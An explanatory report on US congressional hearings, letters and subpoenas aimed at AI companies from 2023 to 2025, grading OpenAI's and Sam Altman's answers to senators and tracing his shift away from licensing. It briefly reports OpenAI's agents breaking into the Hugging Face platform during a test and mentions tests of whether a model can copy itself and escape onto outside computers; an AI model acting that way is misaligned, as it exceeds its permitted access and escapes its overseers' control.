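# Congressional hearings and senators' letters to leading AI companies, 2023–2025: what they disclosed and what they changed

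## The tools Congress has and how to judge what they produce

The United States Congress does most of its work in committees, and its members gather facts for writing laws partly by questioning private companies. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, they began to question the companies that build artificial intelligence. From 2023 to 2025 they held public hearings with AI executives and former employees, and wrote letters asking how companies tested their models, what dangers they had found and how managers treated staff who raised concerns. Federal law required the developers to publish very little of this, so what the public learned depended on which tool a member used and how far the company chose to cooperate.

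The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. Courts infer the power to investigate from the power to legislate, and it reaches private firms as long as the inquiry serves a legislative purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's handbook for members, the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), most oversight relies on informal contact and voluntary compliance. Congress can also compel disclosure, which the Supreme Court justified in 1927 on the ground that information people volunteer "is not always accurate or complete".

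### Requests that a company may refuse

The simplest tool is the member letter, a written request from one or more members of Congress. Any member may send one to any company, set a deadline and give a copy to the press. The company may lawfully ignore it, even if it comes from a committee's chair, the majority-party member who leads the committee and controls its agenda. The Georgetown law professor David Rapallo notes in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (2026) that no request is binding until a subpoena follows, whoever signed it. A subpoena is a committee's formal order to produce documents or testify, with legal penalties for refusal.

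Who signs a letter matters because some signers can follow it with a subpoena. On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it was investigating possible conflicts of interest in the way nonprofit money flows into start-ups. In most House committees the chair can follow such a letter by issuing a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the minority party's most senior member. Four months later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether the company had rejected any recommendation from its own Safety and Security Committee. Blumenthal had chaired the Senate's first major hearing on chatbots in 2023, but his party had since lost the majority and he signed only as a senator, so he had no power of his own to make OpenAI answer.

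A minority member needs votes from the majority to issue a subpoena, and Rapallo concedes that the chances of getting them are small. Minority members can still question witnesses at hearings, talk to whistleblowers, hold their own events and publish their own reports. Senators can also slow unrelated business until they get what they want, though this works better on government agencies than on software companies.

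Companies often answer without a subpoena. Rapallo cites a two-year House investigation of drug prices that collected 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without issuing one. A firm that ignores a chair may face a hearing or a subpoena, and a ranking member it ignores may become chair after the next election. A company that receives a joint letter from both can't count on one party to protect it. The House cybersecurity subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles (2026), and its ranking member sent a joint letter to OpenAI on 31 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

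Much of the questioning happens in private. In a voluntary staff interview, committee employees question people from the company by phone, in a briefing or in a longer transcribed session. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a guide for the law firm's clients, advises witnesses to know the deposition rules before negotiating such an interview. A deposition is a compulsory private session under oath, often run by committee lawyers, and the committee can subpoena a witness who resists. For 2025 and 2026, the House gave deposition power to every standing committee except the Committee on Rules. A Senate committee has this power only if the Senate grants it.

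Hearings are public. Committees normally invite witnesses, and an executive may decline. An oath changes voluntary testimony only by making a lie perjury. It does not oblige anyone to attend, and committees differ on whether to ask for it. In the printed record of the hearing on 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal explains that the committee swears in its witnesses by custom. Altman, the scientist Gary Marcus and an IBM executive then took the oath.

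After a hearing, senators may send a witness written questions, called questions for the record, and the answers join the official record. Four senators sent them to Altman after the 2023 hearing. They suit technical subjects because the witness has time to look things up and cannot use up a senator's speaking time. They also give the company's lawyers time to draft the answers. A witness who ignores them breaks no law unless the committee then issues a subpoena.

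### Subpoenas and contempt

The House and Senate have very different rules for issuing subpoenas. In the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations let a chair issue a subpoena without either the ranking member's consent or a committee vote.

Much of the Senate's questioning of AI companies ran through the Judiciary and Commerce committees. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025 and 2026 require the committee chair to get the ranking member's agreement or win a vote before issuing a subpoena. If a member objects to voting, the chair needs twelve votes to end debate, at least one of them from the minority. The rule gives no subpoena power to subcommittee chairs, the post Blumenthal held in 2023. On the Commerce Committee, the ranking member has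 72 hours to object to a subpoena. The chair can then call a vote, but Covington's lawyers note that the minority can defeat it by staying out of the room, since a quorum for a subpoena must include at least one minority member. In June 2025 the committee still had no new rules, probably because its chair, Ted Cruz, wanted the power to subpoena alone. So a letter from a Senate chair usually carries a weaker threat of subpoena than the same letter from a House chair, and a Senate letter signed by both parties carries a stronger threat than either.

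A company is legally required to comply with a properly issued committee subpoena. The Fifth Amendment lets an executive refuse to give testimony that could incriminate him, but corporations do not have that right. Congress also claims it can disregard attorney-client privilege, though committees often respect it. The recipient generally cannot ask a court to cancel a subpoena in advance. It has to refuse to comply and raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. A subpoena can also remain in force over time. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* includes a reminder to companies, including OpenAI, that the committee's subpoenas are "continuing in nature" and cover new messages.

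Congress has three ways to enforce a subpoena.

- Criminal contempt makes wilful refusal a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison. The committee reports the refusal, the full chamber by custom votes on it, and the case goes to the US Attorney in Washington. A conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the information.
- Civil enforcement is a lawsuit. If the judge orders compliance and the witness still refuses, the judge can impose penalties for contempt of court. This is the route most likely to produce documents.
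- Inherent contempt lets a chamber arrest and hold a person by its own authority. Neither chamber seems to have used it since the 1930s.

The weak point in enforcing subpoenas is the Justice Department, which does not have to prosecute when Congress refers a case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025). In September 2024 the Senate voted unanimously to refer Ralph de la Torre, the head of a bankrupt hospital chain, for criminal contempt after he skipped a hearing despite a subpoena. It was the Senate's first criminal contempt vote in 53 years, according to Inside Political Law's *An Empty Chair and a Not So Empty Threat* (2024). Almost two years later, the chair and ranking member of the committee concerned, Cassidy and Sanders (2026), wrote to the Acting Attorney General that the US Attorney still had not acted.

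### The laws against lying to Congress

Perjury, one of three relevant federal crimes, is a wilful lie under oath about something material (section 1621 of the federal criminal code). Enough members must be present when the witness lies, normally two in a House committee and one in a Senate committee. A written answer sent weeks after a hearing therefore probably falls outside the perjury law, unless the witness swears to it separately.

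Section 1001 makes wilfully false statements punishable by up to five years in prison, even when they are not made under oath. It applies to staff interviews as well as hearings. For the legislative branch, however, the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* limits the section to administrative matters and to investigations under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. That wording covers a false reply to a committee's investigation, but it may not cover a false reply to a letter that one senator sent on personal initiative. The section may therefore apply to replies to a chair's letter but not to a minority member's. Section 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a committee inquiry, for instance by destroying documents or making misleading statements.

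Congress can recommend charges under these laws, but only the executive branch can bring them. The laws also encourage vague replies, which senators may not intend, because a specific claim that turns out to be false carries legal risk, while a general paragraph about taking safety seriously carries hardly any.

### The main inquiries, 2023 to 2025

| Date | Tool | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
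| 16 May 2023 | Senate hearing, under oath | OpenAI, IBM | Rules for AI |
| June 2023 | Senators' letter | Meta | Leak of its language model LLaMA |
| July 2024 | Senators' letter | OpenAI | Safety work and treatment of staff who raise concerns |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate hearing | Former staff of OpenAI and Google, among others | Insiders' views of AI companies |
| 25 February 2025 | House subpoenas | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and three others | Foreign rules on online speech |
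| May 2025 | Senate hearing | OpenAI and others | AI competition |
| 2025, several dates | Letters and a hearing | Meta, OpenAI and others | Chatbots and children |
| 5 November 2025 | House subpoena | OpenAI | Foreign rules on online speech |

Both sets of subpoenas in the table came from Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, who wanted the companies' communications with foreign governments about speech rules (House Judiciary Committee, *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship*, 2025; Bloomberg Law, *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules*, 2025). The safety inquiries listed here relied on letters and hearings. No witness at the Senate Judiciary Committee's September 2024 hearing worked for an AI developer at the time, according to the witness list in *Oversight of AI* (2024).

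### Six grades for a reply

A company can send a ten-page reply that discloses nothing, so length doesn't show a reply's value. This report sorts the outcomes into six grades. To illustrate them, suppose a senator asks an invented company, Fernhill, who checked whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and how long they had. The question is about pre-deployment testing, the tests for dangerous abilities or failures that a developer runs before it releases a model.

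1. No answer. Fernhill misses the deadline, or writes two pages about its deep commitment to safety and never mentions the testers.
2. Restatement of public material. Fernhill replies that outside experts tested the model. The same sentence already stands in its system card, the document a developer publishes on a model's tests, known risks and safeguards.
3. New information. Fernhill names the laboratory and discloses that the testers had four days and did not finish.
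4. Promise. Fernhill undertakes to give outside testers six weeks with its next model. Nobody can fine the company if it forgets. (The voluntary commitments, the safety promises that leading AI companies made to the White House from July 2023, have the same weakness.)
5. Changed practice. Fernhill releases its next model, and the laboratory confirms that its staff had the six weeks.
6. Legal duty. Congress passes a law that requires six weeks of outside testing before release, with a penalty for skipping it.

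Each question gets its own grade, because one letter often mixes a useful disclosure with a page of old blog posts. An answer that both discloses a fact and makes a promise can get two grades. Telling a restatement from new information requires comparing the answer with everything the company had published by that date, which is slow but leaves little room for subjective judgment. Showing that a company changed its practice or took on a legal duty requires evidence from after the reply.

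The list runs roughly from least to most binding, but a less binding result can be more valuable. The admission that testers had only four days, for example, may do more good than a promise that nobody checks. The grades also don't measure truth, since something graded as a new fact may be false and outsiders often can't check it.

### Three checks on cause

If Fernhill does give its next testers six weeks, the senator's office will probably claim credit. Three checks help decide whether it deserves any.

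An inquiry can have caused a change only if the company decided on the change after learning that questions were coming. Senators often write in response to a news story, and by then the company may already be fixing the problem. Managers may also decide on a change weeks before announcing it, so a change announced after an inquiry may have been decided before it. But executives have good reason to fix problems before a hearing, so a change made between learning of the hearing and attending it can still be a result of the hearing.

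One test of whether an inquiry caused a change is whether the company had already planned or announced it, which earlier policies, blog posts and staff memos can show. The company's own account is much weaker evidence. Companies like to say they had been working on the matter for months, to make the change look voluntary, but may credit the senator when that suits them. Sometimes an inquiry speeds up an existing plan, which is a real effect but a smaller one than causing the change.

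The hardest check is whether the press, a lawsuit, a regulator or staff pressure could explain the change instead, because these pressures tend to arrive together. For example, Ogles's subcommittee wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and Blumenthal wrote in September. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) served OpenAI with a subpoena over what appears to be the same incident, ordering the company to appear and bring documents. If OpenAI later changed how it isolates its test agents, a letter would be a poor first guess at the reason, because the company could lawfully ignore it.

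If a company's change matches an unusual detail in a senator's question that no journalist or court had raised, that suggests the question prompted it. If rival companies that received no letter made the same change in the same month, the cause was probably something else. Internal documents that emerge in a lawsuit are stronger evidence than either of these, but rarer. When there is no such evidence, it is fair to say only that the inquiry may have contributed to the change. A stronger conclusion requires that the change came after the question, had not already been planned, and is not explained equally well by some other pressure.

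### When nobody answers

An inquiry that fails every one of these checks can still be worthwhile, partly because of the record it leaves. The printed volume of the May 2023 hearing contains the sworn testimony, the senators' written questions, the witnesses' answers and ten outside submissions, one of which runs to more than 1,200 pages. Blumenthal opened that hearing by calling it the first in a series meant to write the rules of AI. Anyone drafting a bill can take definitions and proposals from the volume, and a plaintiff's lawyer can compare an executive's sworn testimony from 2023 with what the company did in 2025.

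Unanswered questions are useful too. When a senator writes to describe a danger and ask what a company is doing about it, the letter is dated evidence that the company was warned. If someone later suffers that harm and sues, the company will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The plaintiff can also ask a judge to order the release of the documents the senator requested but never received. Good questions help later investigators, whether a state attorney general with subpoena power or the same senator after an election changes the majority.

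Many hearing volumes go unread, so a claim that a hearing record is valuable needs evidence that a later bill, court filing or investigation drew on it. That evidence can take years to appear.

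## Sam Altman's Senate testimony in 2023 and 2025

Altman testified under oath before a Senate committee in May 2023, answered written questions that June, and testified before a different Senate committee in May 2025. At the first hearing he asked Congress to require companies like his to obtain a licence for their most powerful models, but at the second he said a heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous".

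### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Blumenthal chaired the hearing for a Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as ranking member. The session ran almost three hours. The committee's printed record lists thirteen senators, four of them from outside the subcommittee. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Marcus had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of systems like ChatGPT.

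The senators were friendly. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Many of his colleagues regretted that Congress had never regulated social media and wanted to do better this time. The senators asked far more about the laws Congress might write than about the results of OpenAI's own tests.

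In his opening statement Altman suggested licensing, a rule that a developer needs government permission to build or release certain models. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, got the detailed version. He told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. Then he asked each of them for two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed these:

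1. A new agency would license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards built on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do serious harm. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release.
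3. Independent experts, belonging neither to the company nor to the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models such a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing power used in training, though the number would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents.

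Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover a technology as broad as AI. Altman replied that he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do in 2023. OpenAI loosely defines AGI as a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that a few corporations would control the technology. Altman agreed that only a small number could afford to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, and concluded that "there needs to be incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". He told another senator that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He said small start-ups and open-source projects should have room to work, although they too would have to follow some rules.

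Hawley asked about a recent open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, one of the few specific, checkable facts about the company's plans to emerge that morning. He opposed a pause for a set period and preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass.

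Montgomery argued for a rival approach that IBM calls "precision regulation". Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would cover the riskiest uses, which the law would define. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and companies would have to test high-risk systems for bias and other harms. She pointed to the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorts AI products by risk.

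Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Christina Montgomery of IBM whether the country needed an agency for AI. "I don't think so," she said, and he told her he couldn't understand how anyone could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever. She argued that existing regulators could act on present harms while a new agency was still being set up. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Cory Booker questioned her later, she accepted that Congress might need a specialised agency in addition to the existing regulators.

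Hirono made the better objection to IBM's plan to regulate uses. The same tool can write a joke or election disinformation, so a rule about uses would have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones among the millions made to a single product. IBM and OpenAI disagreed mainly about when a model becomes dangerous. If the harm comes from what people do with it, rules on hiring, lending and elections will catch most of it. But a model that can copy itself onto other computers is dangerous before any customer uses it. No witness claimed that such a model existed in 2023, so IBM's position was easier to defend on the evidence at the time.

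Marcus's plan was closer to Altman's. Marcus wanted a safety review, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before a product reached 100 million people. He also wanted a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and public money for safety research.

### The written answers of 22 June 2023

After the hearing, four senators sent Altman ten numbered questions, and he replied to all ten in one letter, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). The main public documents to compare his replies with are the GPT-4 System Card, published in March 2023, and his long written statement from the hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023).

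| Question | Reply | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy 1: What should Congress consider when it writes an AI law? | Support for registration, disclosure and licensing of future top models | Restatement |
| Kennedy 2: Which dangerous-capability tests do you use? | The GPT-4 System Card, with page numbers | Restatement |
| Kennedy 3: Which tests must a model pass before release? | No list; an account of internal review, including a safety board | New information; promise |
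| Tillis 1: What threatens creators, and what will you do about it? | Creators' hopes and worries; more talks | No answer |
| Tillis 2: What records do you keep of copyrighted training material? | Records exist; some history of a music model | New information, though slight |
| Tillis 3: Will creators get control, including over works already used? | Existing opt-outs; nothing on works already used | Restatement |
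| Durbin 1: Can AI be safe for children, and how? | Age limits, banned content, no advertising | Restatement |
| Durbin 2: Which guardrails do you support? | The text sent to Kennedy for question 1 | Restatement |
| Durbin 3: What should a liability law contain? | Responsibility shared among developers, businesses and users | New information |
| Blumenthal 1: How should AI developers credit and pay creators? | Artists who use AI; one licensing deal by name | Restatement |

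Kennedy's second and third questions followed up on a promise Altman made at the hearing. Altman had offered Kennedy's office "a long other list" of important tests, and when Kennedy asked him to send it, he said, "We will do that." Altman sent the System Card, with page numbers for the list of safety challenges, the evaluations and the safeguards. The card fills about sixty pages of the printed volume, compared with eleven for all the answers. It had been public since March, and Altman's May statement had cited it repeatedly in its notes.

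The reply about the tests a model must pass is the most informative of the ten, but it does not contain what Kennedy asked for. Altman explained that OpenAI tests a completely new model extensively and runs only some of those tests on a small update. A safety board examines models likely to have much greater and more novel abilities than earlier models, often because OpenAI used far more computing power to train them. The board does not examine models technically similar to those already on the market. For some risks, the company sets a numerical target, such as the share of requests in a risk category that the model should refuse. For others, staff judge whether their understanding of the danger has "converged" to a stable point.

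Altman gave no figure for any target and no list of tests, so a senator reading the letter couldn't tell whether any model had ever failed. Neither his spoken nor his written testimony had mentioned the safety board, so its existence was probably new to the senators. The printed record has no second round of questions in which they could have asked who sat on the board or whether it could stop a release. Former insiders who testified in September 2024 gave accounts that conflict with Altman's description of OpenAI's safeguards.

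Five weeks earlier, Altman had asked Congress to require "specific tests that a model has to pass", but his own company evidently had no fixed set of them. He told Kennedy that OpenAI and its main rivals were still working out standard tests for dangerous abilities, which was a fair description of the science in 2023. The lack of standard tests was also a gap in the licensing plan, because an agency can't hold companies to tests that nobody has written.

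The letter contains one promise, that OpenAI intended to publish more about how it decides on releases, and the company did so. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the 2025 hearing, includes a written answer in which Altman refers to a public "preparedness framework" describing how the company evaluates and reduces potential harms. Kennedy can claim little credit for this, because the letter presented publication as something OpenAI already meant to do, and the voluntary commitments to the White House came a month later.

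Altman claimed more in his spoken testimony than his documents support. He told the senators that before any release OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". The matching sentence in his written statement says only that it engages them "for feedback". The statement does describe outside specialists who probed GPT-4 for weaknesses, and a preliminary evaluation by a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. But it mentions audit reports only in connection with the company's security controls, and the June letter refers to external experts without mentioning audits. No senator asked who had conducted audits or what they covered.

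Kennedy had asked about the most important factors in writing a law, and Durbin had asked which specific guardrails Altman supported. Altman gave both the same five paragraphs, word for word. In them he endorses work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards, and supports licences for future generations of the most capable models. He also lists open questions, such as how to define those models without burdening small firms. He does not mention the new agency or the independent audits he had proposed to Kennedy in person.

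Durbin got a better answer to his question on liability. At the hearing Altman had said he did not yet know the right answer. By June he had taken the position that responsibility should fall on AI developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users, according to the choices each controls. A court would ask whether the developer had set clear rules and built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had ignored or defeated them. OpenAI writes the usage rules, so it would often do well under this test. The answer still helped anyone drafting a bill by showing how the company would want liability divided. The letter does not address Hawley's much simpler suggestion, a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue.

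Four of the ten questions concerned creative work, including the only one Blumenthal sent. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, asked how far OpenAI had kept records of copyrighted material in its training data. Altman wrote that the company "keeps records related to these development activities", but did not say whether those records identify individual songs or books. He added that OpenAI had talked to a leading music industry organisation that he did not name around the release of Jukebox, an experimental music generator from 2020, and had done no significant work on the model since. Asked how OpenAI planned to address threats to creators, he described what creators hope and fear and promised to keep listening, but gave no plan.

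In the reply on children, Altman wrote, "We do not sell ads", and added that OpenAI did not try to maximise the time people spent with its products. That matched the company's business at the time. But when Booker asked at the hearing whether OpenAI would ever turn to advertising, Altman had answered, "I wouldn't say never", a qualification the letter leaves out.

### Promises made in the room

There is no public record that Altman followed up on several commitments he made at the hearing. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican speaking for her state's musicians, asked whether he favoured something like SoundExchange, which collects digital royalties for recordings. He had not heard of it, but agreed to get back to her. He also offered to send her office figures on how many people used Jukebox. When she asked him to commit to training only on works whose creators had consented, he replied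 that Jukebox was not a product and did not make the commitment. Blackburn sent no written questions in 2023, so the printed hearing volume contains no further answers to her. OpenAI may have answered her privately.

Senator Blackburn returned to the subject of paying artists in 2025, when she sat on the Commerce Committee. OpenAI had argued publicly that American companies would fall behind China unless they could rely broadly on fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Blackburn asked whether Altman wanted the United States to treat intellectual property more as China does. In the committee's record, Altman replied by defending existing American law, including fair use, and did not mention paying artists. In 2023 he had told her that "no matter what the law is", the right thing was to make sure creators benefited significantly.

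Altman also offered to follow up with Ossoff on which abilities should trigger a licence, and to send Kennedy names of people qualified to run the new agency. The volume contains neither the follow-up nor the names. A senator who wants a public answer to a request made in a hearing has to repeat it as a question for the record.

In their last exchange, Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman, who was under oath, said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." OpenAI later stated on its web page about its structure that he held no equity directly but had an indirect interest through an investment fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he had once led. The fund had put a small sum into OpenAI.

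Both statements can be literally true, and failing to mention a small indirect holding falls well short of a wilful, material lie. But the senators got the impression that Altman had nothing to gain, which he could have corrected with one more sentence, and several of them then praised his values. Kennedy's question also didn't cover financial interests in other companies that might profit from dealing with OpenAI, which are closer to what the House Oversight Committee began investigating in 2026.

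In his 2023 statement, Altman also assured senators that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, and that any profit above the cap belonged to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Two years later Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, noted that OpenAI now intended to remove the cap. Altman replied that the non-profit would keep control and that the business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. He did not defend the removal of the cap or say what would replace it.

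### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to steer the agency or rules meant to restrain it. Marcus raised this danger at the 2023 hearing, without accusing Altman of wanting it. He warned that a government could appear to act while imposing so many requirements that "only the big players can do it". OpenAI, with billions of dollars from Microsoft, could pay for tests, lawyers and delays that a start-up with twenty employees probably could not. On this view, a company that asks for licences is asking the government to keep out its future competitors.

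Hawley preferred lawsuits to a new agency because, he said, regulators usually fall under the control of the industries they supervise. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, thought an agency could work, but only with its own scientific staff. Otherwise, he told the witnesses, "you guys will run circles around them." Altman's offer to recommend people to run the agency shows how easily industry control can start. Companies would employ many of the people who understood the models, so a new regulator would have to hire from them or take their advice.

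Altman answered the charge about competition by saying that his scheme would apply only above a high threshold, and he repeatedly asked senators to spare small firms, researchers and open-source projects. The other witnesses' positions also complicate the charge. Marcus distrusted OpenAI, which he described as largely beholden to Microsoft, yet he wanted an agency at least as much as Altman did. IBM, a far larger and older company than OpenAI, resisted the idea.

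How much the exemption would help small firms depends on the threshold. A threshold set at a large amount of computing power would exempt them at first, but Altman told Ossoff that it might have to come down as training methods became more efficient, which would bring smaller projects under the rules. A threshold based on what models can do, which he preferred, has the same problem, because abilities that only the leading companies' models have today become cheap. In his 2025 statement, he estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. That figure is for running models, and training costs may fall at a different rate. But if they fall quickly, start-ups would reach a fixed threshold within a few years, and the exemption would cover fewer of them unless regulators kept raising the threshold.

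Altman's motives are harder to judge. Marcus, who testified alongside him, told the senators that Altman's fears seemed sincere. But a sincere person can still propose a rule that helps his own company, and asking for a law that nobody has drafted requires no sacrifice. Blumenthal said that many industries favour rules in general but dislike every specific one. That September, he and Hawley put licensing into a legislative framework, which gave the companies an actual proposal to support or oppose.

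Altman's later conduct counts against the simplest version of the charge, that OpenAI wanted licences mainly to shut out rivals. If that had been the aim, it had more reason to want them in 2025, when cheaper competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek were drawing attention, but by then Altman had stopped asking for them. This fits better with the view that OpenAI never expected a licensing law to pass, or that it placed little value on the protection.

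### The hearing of 8 May 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, held the second hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race". Altman testified alongside Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

Cruz framed the 2025 hearing as a choice between America's tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". He called government testing schemes and guidance documents a wolf in sheep's clothing, and complained that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism". Altman put his prepared remarks aside, said Cruz had inspired him, and told a story about growing up with a computer in St Louis. "I do not want to live in Europe either," he added. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman,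 2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". Senators had also been friendly in 2023, but at that time being friendly meant saying that AI needed rules.

In the exchange that made news, Cruz asked how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who reported that Altman said it would be disastrous to require government approval before a model's release.

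Wildeford's version drops "heavy-handed" and the reference to Europe, both of which made it easy for Altman to say yes. Altman could argue that he had rejected only a heavy-handed system, not every form of approval. Still, the licensing agency he proposed in 2023 was a prior-approval process, since a company could not have released a model if it had no licence or if the model failed the agency's tests. He did not tell Cruz that a lighter version might be worth having.

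Other answers point the same way.

- The prepared statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's record doesn't ask for a licence, an agency or an audit.
- When Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member, asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." His written reply to her was warmer, and suggested that NIST could improve the science of testing models.
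- Asked about limits on state AI laws, he wanted one federal approach with a "light touch".

Altman still accepted some regulation in 2025. He told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that a risk-based approach made sense, and he told another senator that "of course" there would have to be some guardrails. He had already made the argument about China in 2023. When a senator asked then what could go wrong with an AI agency, the first danger he named was slowing American industry while China or someone else moved faster.

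Cruz overstated the witnesses' agreement. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he said all four had agreed that the heavy-handed approach would be disastrous. But in the last minutes of the hearing, Smith, whose company was a major investor in OpenAI, had told him that the federal government should be able to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". Smith was still leaving room for something like the check that Altman had stopped requesting.

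When Altman described what had changed since his last appearance, he pointed to ChatGPT's popularity. It had been a curiosity in 2023, and now more than 500 million people used it every week. That may be a reason to avoid breaking a useful service, but it doesn't explain why the most powerful future models no longer need a licence. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a "notable shift in posture" by some industry leaders, including Altman. One guess, from the post on thezvi, is that he was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". The contrast between the chairs of the two hearings makes that plausible but doesn't confirm it.

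When Altman stopped asking for licensing in 2025, he thought the systems that had justified it were less than four years away. In 2023 he had told Hirono that AGI might take a long time, but in his 2025 statement he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching it during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. This forecast undermines the possible defence that he had proposed licences only for systems approaching AGI and that models in 2025 had not reached that point.

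After the 2025 hearing, nine senators sent Altman 49 questions, nearly five times as many as in 2023, and many of his replies were no more specific than before. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how many gigawatt-hours of electricity OpenAI had used to train its model GPT-4.1. The reply contained two paragraphs on efficiency and no figure. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained its voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Altman wrote that the company "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology", which avoids saying yes. He answered the next question, about similar commitments that companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, more directly, and the difference looks deliberate. He wrote that OpenAI remained committed to fulfilling them and linked to a progress report.

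None of the 49 questions was about why Altman had given up on the licensing agency he proposed in 2023, though senators could have found the proposal in the published record of that year's hearing. His opening statement and written answers don't explain it either.

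## OpenAI's answers to senators' letters in 2024

By the summer of 2024, senators were much less friendly to OpenAI than they had been at Altman's first hearing. In under three weeks, three groups of lawmakers wrote to him about rushed safety tests and contracts that kept former employees quiet. OpenAI replied to the first letter in writing but did not answer several of the questions in it, and no written reply to the other two appears to be public. The company changed some of the practices the lawmakers criticised, but it had made the biggest changes before the letters arrived.

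### What prompted the letters

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. The ban lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed violated the agreement, according to the Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. For many people that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

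Altman soon apologised in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the threat should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained company papers that cast doubt on his denial. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the threat, though this doesn't prove that he had read the terms. Bloomberg (2024) reported that on 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement.

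In June a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about dangers without breaking a contract. Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, attached the letter to his Senate testimony that September.

In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. A company representative said OpenAI had "squeezed" the tests into a week. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

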